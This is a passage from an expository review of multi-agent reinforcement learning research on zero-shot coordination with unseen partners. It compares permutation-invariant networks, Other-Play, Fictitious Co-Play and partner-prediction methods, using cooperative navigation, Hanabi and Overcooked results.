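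In *PIC*, Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2019) had already tried training only the critic on shuffled observations and actions. With three agents, this barely changed the average reward in cooperative navigation, from −362.7 to −361.8. Reordering the critic's inputs may not be enough, or reward may be a poor measure of what shuffling changes, as the Tartu distances suggest.

### Networks that cannot depend on order

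A network's structure can make the order of its inputs irrelevant. *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard definitions. Let $\sigma$ be any reordering of a list $x$. A function is permutation invariant if

$$f(\sigma \cdot x) = f(x),$$

and permutation equivariant if $f(\sigma \cdot x) = \sigma \cdot f(x)$, so that its outputs change places along with its inputs. Taking the maximum of a list, for instance, is invariant, while doubling every number in it is equivariant. As *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021) points out, training on shuffled inputs makes a network only approximately invariant, and only if it has enough capacity to learn all the patterns. An invariant structure guarantees the property even if the order never changes in training.

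Liu and colleagues built such a critic. It processes every agent's observation and action with the same weights, mixes in an average over the other agents, and takes the maximum over all agents for each feature. The table gives average rewards in cooperative navigation over five runs.

| Agents | Ordinary critic | Ordinary critic, shuffled | Invariant critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −362.7 | −361.8 | −356.0 |
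| 6 | −3,943 | −4,025 | −3,383 |
| 15 | −6,490 | −6,280 | −1,999 |
| 30 | −20,722 | −21,205 | −11,363 |

The invariant critic's advantage over the ordinary one was significant with six or more agents, but not with three ($p = 0.19$). This makes sense because three agents have only six possible orders, all of which an ordinary critic can learn, whereas 15 agents have more than a trillion. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar advantage for another invariant critic in the same task with 6, 15, 30 and 200 agents.

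But the critic plays no part after training, so these results do not show that the actors lost their habits. The actor would need to be invariant to the order in which its partners and the landmarks are listed, because reordering them changes nothing on the plane and so should not change the agent's push. An actor that was invariant to the order of the landmarks could not prefer landmark 2 for its number, because it could not tell which one that was. None of the three Tartu schemes changes the order of the landmarks.

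Patil and colleagues developed Diamond Attention, a policy network that treats agents and landmarks as sets. Because copies of one network might all make the same choice, each agent draws a random number at every step and ignores agents with lower numbers. The agent with the highest number therefore attends only to the landmarks, while the one with the lowest attends to everyone. On continuous coordination tasks, a policy trained with four agents also worked with two to eight. This is evidence that the policy can handle different team sizes, but the added teammates were copies of the same network, so the result doesn't show how well it would work with unfamiliar partners.

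### Sharing a network among some of the agents

*Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method between full sharing and separate networks, which chooses which agents should share. Before reinforcement learning begins, the agents act at random. One network turns each agent's number into a short code, and another uses the code, together with the agent's observation and action, to predict the next observation and reward. Agents for which the same action has similar consequences end up with similar codes. A clustering algorithm then groups the codes, and the agents in each group share one network.

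Christianos and colleagues tested this on a variant of the navigation task with coloured landmarks. Each agent has to reach the landmark that matches its colour, but it cannot see its own colour. With 15 agents and three colours, the best total rewards averaged −180 with selective sharing, −190 with separate networks, and −612 with one network for all. Giving the fully shared network each agent's number as an input improved its result to −221. Increasing that network's capacity did not solve the problem in a harder variant, and they suspect that learning one agent's task interferes with learning another's.

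The coloured task assigns roles in advance, whereas agents in ordinary cooperative navigation have to divide them among themselves. Those agents all have the same dynamics and reward, so selective sharing would probably put them in a single group and work like the shared scheme from Tartu. Christianos and colleagues leave identical agents that need different roles to future work, but suggest that regrouping the agents after some training might reveal such roles. *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (2022) confirms the limitation in StarCraft battles, where the method tended to group units by their initial attributes and did not account for units of the same type taking on different functions as they learn.

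## Later methods for cooperating with unseen partners

None of the three Tartu schemes produced agents that could reliably take whichever landmark was free. Later researchers have either changed the training experience, so that an agent can't rely on one team's habits, or trained the agent to predict what others will do. They didn't repeat the Tartu test with fixed-goal agents, so we have to infer how each method would affect cooperative navigation.

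### Other-Play and the lever game

Hu and colleagues explain Other-Play with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they earn the amount written on it, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9.

Two agents that train together learn to pull the same lever out of the nine that pay 1.0. They settle on one by chance, so agents from different training runs match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Two strangers who both pulled the 0.9 lever would earn 0.9 every time. Ordinary self-play never leads to that lever, because a team that trains together can earn 1.0 by settling on one of the others.

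Self-play maximises the expected return $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ of two policies that learn together. Other-Play instead maximises

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J\left(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of reordering the nine 1.0 levers. If $\pi^2$ pulls lever 4 and $\phi$ swaps levers 4 and 7, then $\phi(\pi^2)$ pulls lever 7. No relabelling in $\Phi$ moves the 0.9 lever, because swapping it with another would change the rewards.

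Suppose the two agents pull the 0.9 lever with probabilities $x$ and $y$. Relabelling spreads the partner's other pulls evenly over the nine 1.0 levers, so

$$J_{OP} = 0.9\,xy + \frac{(1-x)(1-y)}{9}.$$

This is 0.9 when both agents always pull the 0.9 lever and 0.11 when neither ever does. Increasing $x$ raises this value only if $y$ is above about 0.11. Agents that start by pulling all ten levers equally often have $y = 0.10$, which is slightly too low, so the result can depend on the starting weights. In the experiment, which averaged results over 30 seeds, the Other-Play agents settled on the 0.9 lever and earned as much with partners from other runs as with their training partners.

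Hu and colleagues train agents this way by giving each agent its own random relabelling in each episode, which applies to both its observations and its actions. In Hanabi they relabel the five colours, so a card that is blue to one agent may be red to its partner. They also tried an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether each of its own hidden cards is playable, discardable or unknown.

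| Training in Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly improved cross-play with almost no loss in self-play performance. Training agents to predict cards improved cross-play even more, without relabelling anything or predicting the partner's moves. Hu and colleagues suggest that this task encourages agents to act on what a hint literally reveals, which is the same for every partner.

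Relabelling removes only conventions that depend on the labels. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that stays the same however the colours are reordered. Relabelling has the same weakness in the two-round lever game of Treutlein and colleagues, where agents can repeat or switch. The designer also has to know the symmetries in advance.

Other researchers have built the same idea into the network or the test. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) restricts policies to those that treat interchangeable levers alike, and it arrives at the same 0.9 lever in the lever game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests language models with repeated lever games. Each player receives the lever numbers in its own random order, so two models can't coordinate simply by both choosing lever 1.

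### Relabelling agents or landmarks

Like Other-Play, agent shuffling draws a new random order for each episode. However, it reorders the agents, not the landmarks, and it uses one order for the whole team, whereas Other-Play gives each agent its own.

Fixed roles still work when the agents are shuffled. They would also work if the landmarks were reordered in the same way for everyone, because the agents would still agree on which is landmark 2. They fail only if each agent receives the landmarks in its own random order, as in the label-free problem of Treutlein and colleagues. Other-Play would therefore remove the reward for landmark preferences, which shuffling agents does not do.

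The Tartu training would need only a small change. At the start of each episode, the program would reorder places 5 to 10 of the observation separately for each agent. The pushes could stay as they are.

Teams can also break symmetry by direction, for instance by having the agent further to the left always give way. The square looks the same when mirrored or turned by 90 degrees, so Other-Play could also mirror or turn the plane separately for each agent, as long as it changed the pushes to match.

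Other-Play doesn't give an agent experience with different kinds of partner, because every partner in training is a relabelled version of a policy that is learning the same task in the same way. A scripted agent that never gives way is not among these partners, so an agent trained with Other-Play would cooperate well with it only by luck.

### Partners with different habits and skills

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) use a method called Fictitious Co-Play to train an agent with more varied partners. They first train 32 agents by self-play in Overcooked, each from a different random seed. They save a copy of each agent before training, when it reaches half of its final reward, and at the end of training, which gives 96 partners. They then train a new agent to earn the highest average score with partners drawn from this pool. The partners'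 weights are frozen, so only the new agent adapts.

Partners from different seeds are meant to have different conventions, and those from different stages of training are meant to have different levels of skill. Strouse and colleagues tested each kind of variety by removing the earlier stages from the pool, varying the partners' network architecture, or doing both. The table gives the average number of soups delivered with unseen partners.

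| Training pool | Imitation of people | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds and stages | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Seeds only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Seeds, stages and architectures | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Seeds and architectures | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier stages more than halved the score with the partner that imitated people. It also reduced the pool from 96 partners to 32, so the drop reflects both fewer partners and less variety among them. Varying the architecture without changing the pool size raised the same score from 4.7 to 7.0, which is clearer evidence that variety matters.

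I suspect that part of the benefit comes from learning to work with little help, which has little to do with conventions. A third of the partners in the full pool are untrained, and an agent paired with one has to do nearly all the useful work itself. An agent that has learned to do so will also do well with a slow or confused partner, at least in kitchens where one cook can reach everything. Agents trained without the earlier stages delivered only one soup with untrained partners, so they apparently depended on competent help.

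Fictitious Co-Play also did best with people in an online study, where 114 participants each played 20 one-minute episodes with agents from every training method. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored significantly higher than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a jointly trained population, or with a model that imitated human play. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner.

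The cooks' choice of pot closely parallels landmark preferences. In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used one of them 55.5 per cent of the time, while the other agents strongly preferred a single pot. People also used both. The Fictitious Co-Play agent's nearly equal use of the pots shows that it had no rigid habit, but not that it chose the pot that suited its partner at that moment. The agents had memory and could have learned to recognise partners, as Mon-Williams and colleagues later found in agents trained with varied partners. Strouse and colleagues did not probe their own agents' networks for this.

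A pool of partners trained only for the game's reward can still lack people's habits. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, which takes more moves. All the trained partners make onion soup, so the Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with them disrupts the person's plan. Training more partners from different random seeds would not help, because self-play would lead them all to make onion soup.

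Later methods build varied pools of training partners more deliberately. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trains agents that score badly with one another, and so have different conventions, while discouraging them from sabotaging unfamiliar partners. In its Overcooked study, CoMeDi was the only agent whose average score with people exceeded the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner ($p = 0.045$). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) uses both CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play as baselines.

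### Relabelling a pool of partners

Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, combine a pool of partners with the relabellings of Other-Play. Their agent $\pi_A$ learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_j \sim \Pi,\ \phi \sim \Phi}\left[J\left(\phi(\pi_A), \pi_j\right)\right],$$

where $\Pi$ is a fixed pool of trained partners. The program relabels only what the learning agent observes and does. From the agent's point of view, this is equivalent to relabelling the partner, so a driver who stops at red can also serve as one who stops at green.

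The mathematics looks much like that of Other-Play, but the effect on conventions is almost the opposite. In Other-Play, both sides learn and abandon conventions that fail under relabelling. Here the partners keep their conventions, and the learning agent has to find out which convention its partner is using.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a game of ten equal levers and two rounds. In the second round, each player can see which lever the other pulled in the first. If every partner keeps to its own lever, an agent's best strategy with an unfamiliar partner is to guess in the first round and copy the partner in the second, for an expected total score of 1.1. An agent trained with five such partners has to respond to at most five levers, and may fail to copy a new partner that pulls a different one. With relabelling, the same five partners cover all ten levers. As expected, agents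 trained with relabelling did better with unseen partners.

In Hanabi, the method improved scores with unseen partners from the same kind of population by up to 17 per cent. It also helped with Other-Play agents, which were not in the pool. The benefit should be small if the pool's members hardly use label-based conventions. Hammond and colleagues propose checking this beforehand by measuring how much each pair's score changes when one partner is relabelled.

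Cooperative navigation has few labels, so the method would be easy to apply. Suppose a new agent replaces agent 1 in a trained team with fixed roles. The free landmark is always landmark 1, so the newcomer can learn to go there without looking at its partners. If the program reorders the landmarks in the newcomer's list so that the free one appears under each number equally often, always going to the same number works a third of the time, as in the test with fixed-goal agents. To do better, the newcomer has to look at where its partners are going. A single trained team would be enough to give it a reason to do so, but wouldn't teach it about partners that hesitate or change course.

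### One partner in many environments

A varied pool of partners may not be necessary if the environment varies enough. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, keep a single partner, a copy of the learning policy, and change the environment instead. With $S(\pi, \pi', m)$ for the score of two policies in environment $m$, the two approaches maximise

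$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim P}\left[S(\pi, \pi', m)\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{m \sim M}\left[S(\pi, \pi, m)\right].$$

The left-hand expression averages over a pool of partners $P$ in a single environment, and the right-hand one averages over a set of environments $M$ with a single partner.

Their small test game is almost a two-agent version of cooperative navigation. A red and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid. They earn 3 points for each step they are on different green goal squares, and lose 1 point every step. In the fixed version, each agent is equally far from both goals, so self-play produces arbitrary conventions, such as red going up and blue going down. The cross-environment agents trained with random starting and goal positions, and never with the fixed layout.

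Even so, they scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on the fixed layout, where 1 would mean being on the goals from the first step. An ideal partner needs three steps to reach its goal and scores 0.955, so the gap amounts to arriving about 1.6 steps late. Agents from self-play and from Fictitious Co-Play did significantly worse, although they had trained on that layout. Fictitious Co-Play did better than self-play on the fixed layout but failed when the layout changed slightly.

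In Overcooked, Jha and colleagues generate up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ solvable kitchens and train every method for 3 billion steps. They report that their agents scored higher with people than agents from population-based training, which includes Fictitious Co-Play, and that people rated their agents above those from all the other methods. Fictitious Co-Play's 2021 result is therefore no longer the best. They report higher scores only over population-based training, so some other baseline may have scored as well with people.

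The Tartu results raise an objection, because agents in cooperative navigation developed strong landmark preferences even though every episode already had new starting positions and landmarks. Random positions probably remove only conventions that fail in some layouts. For example, "red goes up" is useless when both goals are on the left, while "go to landmark 2" works in every layout.

Jha and colleagues also train one policy for both agents, so their method most resembles the Tartu scheme with a shared network. That scheme succeeded with fixed-goal partners in only 38 per cent of episodes, so random layouts and a shared policy aren't enough alone. The two studies differ too much in tasks, learning algorithms and amounts of training to isolate the cause of their different results.

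### Learning to predict other agents

In all these methods, reward determines what an agent represents about its partner. Another line of work adds an explicit prediction task. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) reviews the history of this approach.

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network to observe other agents and predict their behaviour. The network separately summarises an agent's lasting character and its current state of mind, and the predictions improve after a few steps of observation.

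Self-Other Modeling (Raileanu and colleagues, 2018) assumes that every agent pursues one of a fixed set of goals, so modelling a partner means working out which goal it has. This would suit cooperative navigation, which has three possible goals, but many tasks have no such set.

LIAM (Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement. Its recurrent network receives only the agent's own information and learns to predict what the other agents observe and do. It needs the other agents' observations and actions only during training, much as MADDPG needs its critics only then.

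### Choosing a response to the predicted partner

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that an agent trained with a large pool of partners tends to learn one compromise policy that is acceptable with everyone. They illustrate this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. Alice receives a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. Bob either guesses the number, which scores 1 point if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or opts out for 0. He learns the true number after each round.

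If Alice uses a different letter for each number, there are 24 possible codes. Bob could opt out whenever he receives a new letter, until he has learned three of them and can infer the fourth. He would opt out only three times and score about 13 points out of 16. A single network with memory could therefore play well with every Alice, but in the experiment it did worse as the pool of partners grew, seemingly because the adaptive policy is hard to learn.

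Ni and colleagues' method, Theory of Mind-based Best Response Selection (TBS), trains several specialists and chooses between them during play. It starts with a pool of agent pairs that trained with different random bonuses for actions such as picking up a plate. To group similar pairs, it compares their cross-play and self-play scores. If $J_{AB}$ is the score when the first agent of pair $A$ plays with the second agent of pair $B$, the similarity of the two pairs is

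$$s = \frac{J_{AB} + J_{BA}}{J_{AA} + J_{BB}}.$$

Two pairs have a similarity near 1 if their members work almost as well after swapping partners as they do with their own. A clustering algorithm groups the pairs, and the program trains one response policy for each group. In one kitchen, ten pairs formed three groups.

The program also trains recurrent networks to predict the partner's next interaction with an object, such as putting an onion in a certain pot. There are 44 possible interactions. One network learns from partners of all groups, and each of the others learns from a single group. During play, TBS compares their predictions by computing

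$$D_i = \sum_{t}\sum_{j} D_{KL}\left(\text{Bern}(c_t^i[j]) \,\|\, \text{Bern}(c_t^{g}[j])\right),$$

where $c_t^i[j]$ is the probability that group network $i$ gives to interaction $j$ at step $t$, and $c_t^g[j]$ is the general network's probability. Each term measures how much two yes-or-no predictions differ. TBS then uses the specialist for the group with the smallest total.

For example, suppose the general network gives a probability of 0.8 that the partner will fetch an onion next, and two group networks give 0.9 and 0.2. The differences are about 0.04 and 0.83, so this prediction favours the first group's specialist. TBS repeats the comparison at every step. It begins each episode with a random specialist because it has no evidence yet.

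These predictions use a definition of intention much like the Tartu one. At every step, the label is the next interaction the partner actually performs. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes agents don't change their minds before then. Because the label refers to the next subgoal rather than the end of the episode, the partner has less time to change its mind and make the label wrong.

With ten unseen partners, TBS matched or beat the single response policy in six of seven kitchens when agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could not. The unseen partners came from the same training procedure as the pool, with different random bonuses, so the test covers new habits of the kind that procedure produces. There were no human participants.

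Several ablations, in which the researchers remove or change one component, help explain the result:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| No selection by predicted intention | Lower scores |
| No clustering of partners | Lower scores |
| Pool of 5 to 75 partners, in one kitchen | Both methods improve with size, TBS more |
| 11, 6 or 44 possible interactions | Similar scores, best with finer distinctions |
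| Predicting basic actions instead of interactions | Slightly lower scores |

Removing the selection step comes closest to isolating the partner model, because it removes the inference about the partner but keeps the specialists. This test shows that choosing a specialist by inference works better than not doing so, but it doesn't show that the choice requires a model of intentions, since predicting basic moves such as "up" or "interact" worked almost as well. TBS also trains several response policies, while its main baseline trains only one, so extra training may explain part of its advantage.

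### Predicting the agent's own rewards

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues suggest that an agent should represent whatever about the other agents affects its own results, and that what is worth predicting therefore differs between tasks. In rock-paper-scissors, only the opponent's next move matters, but in chess a player also has to think about later positions.

Their system, MIX, has four recurrent encoders that each receive the agent's own observation and previous action. The encoders learn to predict, respectively, the other agents' next actions, their current observations, a future state, and the agent's own future rewards. The reward encoder is the new component and supplements the other three.

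It learns by a matching task. Let $u_t$ be the encoder's output at step $t$ after a further layer, and $v_t$ a representation of the total reward over the next few steps. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot v_t / \tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(u_t \cdot v_j / \tau)}\right],$$

where $\tau$ is a constant and the sum covers all the examples in a batch. The loss is small when the output matches the reward that followed better than it matches the rewards in other examples. Details about the other agents that don't affect the reward don't help with this task, so the encoder has no reason to keep them.

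A further layer then combines the four outputs $e_t^k$ into one representation for the policy:

$$z_t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w^k \odot e_t^k.$$

The weights $w^k$ are positive and sum to 1 for each feature. They depend on the current outputs in a way learned during the policy's training. The encoders learn only from their prediction tasks.

Future reward depends on an agent's own skill and position as well as on other agents, so Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested whether a representation of future reward also carries information about opponents. They trained linear probes on the encoders to identify which of the training opponents the agent was facing. As a control, they also probed an untrained encoder with the same architecture. The probes did better on the trained encoders in all three environments. In Kuhn poker, a card game with three cards, probes on the untrained encoder stayed near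 chance, but in the other two environments, some of the information was available without training.

The tasks are Kuhn poker, a pursuit game in which the agent is the prey, a food-gathering game with both shared and competing interests, and a football scenario with six opponents. All are competitive or mixed, so the evidence applies only indirectly to teams like those in cooperative navigation. In the first three tasks, the researchers also tested the methods against opponents not used in training. All methods generally did worse against these opponents, but MIX matched or beat the alternatives in almost every case. In the food-gathering game with the least varied opponents, a method that predicts future states did slightly better.

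The best prediction target varied by task. Predicting future rewards worked best in the pursuit and food-gathering games but poorly in Kuhn poker, where predicting the opponent's observations, which include its hidden card, worked best. Predicting the opponents' actions, the traditional choice, generally did poorly but was competitive in football. These comparisons used opponents from training.

Prediction tasks can also improve learning in ways unrelated to modelling others, so Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared four agents:

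| Agent | Encoder memory | Prediction tasks | Separate encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | No | No | No |
| Plain policy with extra tasks | No | Yes | No |
| One shared encoder | Yes | Yes | No |
| MIX | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MIX did best in the food-gathering game and in football. In the pursuit game, the two intermediate agents beat the plain policy when the prey could see only nearby predators. When the prey could see all the predators, only MIX still had an advantage. Prediction tasks alone therefore don't reliably help an agent. How the network stores and combines the predictions also matters, and MIX's advantage can't be due to memory alone, since the shared encoder has memory too. Testing an agent with four encoders trained only on reward would isolate the effect of the predictions more directly.

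### Better predictions and better scores

Making predictions about partners can help an agent cooperate with unseen ones. The clearest evidence is that TBS scored lower without selection by predicted intention. But better predictions don't always lead to better scores, because a prediction can be accurate about things that don't affect which action is best.

Suppose that agent 1 has to find which of three landmarks its two partners will leave free. Predictor A always identifies the free landmark but can only guess which partner will take which of the other two, so it is right about each partner half the time. Predictor B is always right about agent 2 but has to guess between the two remaining landmarks for agent 3, so its average accuracy is 75 per cent. However, it identifies the free landmark only half the time. Predictor B would therefore do better on a probe for each partner's final landmark,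 even though predictor A is more useful to agent 1. This may be why predicting reward works well in some tasks.

Ni and colleagues found a similar mismatch. They treated the action of the agent that had trained with the unseen partner as the correct response, and measured how often each method chose it. CBPR, an earlier method that chooses between specialists by updating its beliefs about the partner, matched this action more often than TBS, yet TBS had the higher average score. The measure counts every step equally, although a wrong step in an open room lowers the score less than one that blocks the partner. There may also be several good responses to the same partner. Because the measure tests the agent's actions rather than its predictions, it is only indirect evidence about the partner model.

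Neither study compares prediction accuracy with scores across agents that face unseen partners. The MIX probes identified opponents from training. The TBS ablations changed what the networks predicted, but the study doesn't report how accurate those predictions were with unseen partners. We therefore can't tell whether an agent that fails with an unseen partner predicted that partner badly or responded badly to a good prediction.

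Some of the largest improvements in cooperation with strangers came from methods that didn't train agents to predict their partners. Other-Play and card prediction together raised the Hanabi cross-play score from 2.52 to 22.07, and Jha and colleagues improved coordination by varying the environment. An agent also needs to observe some of its partner's behavior before it can model that partner. In the single-round lever game, it must choose before it can learn which of the nine 1.0 levers a stranger prefers, so its best option is the 0.9 lever, which both players can find without knowing anything about each other.
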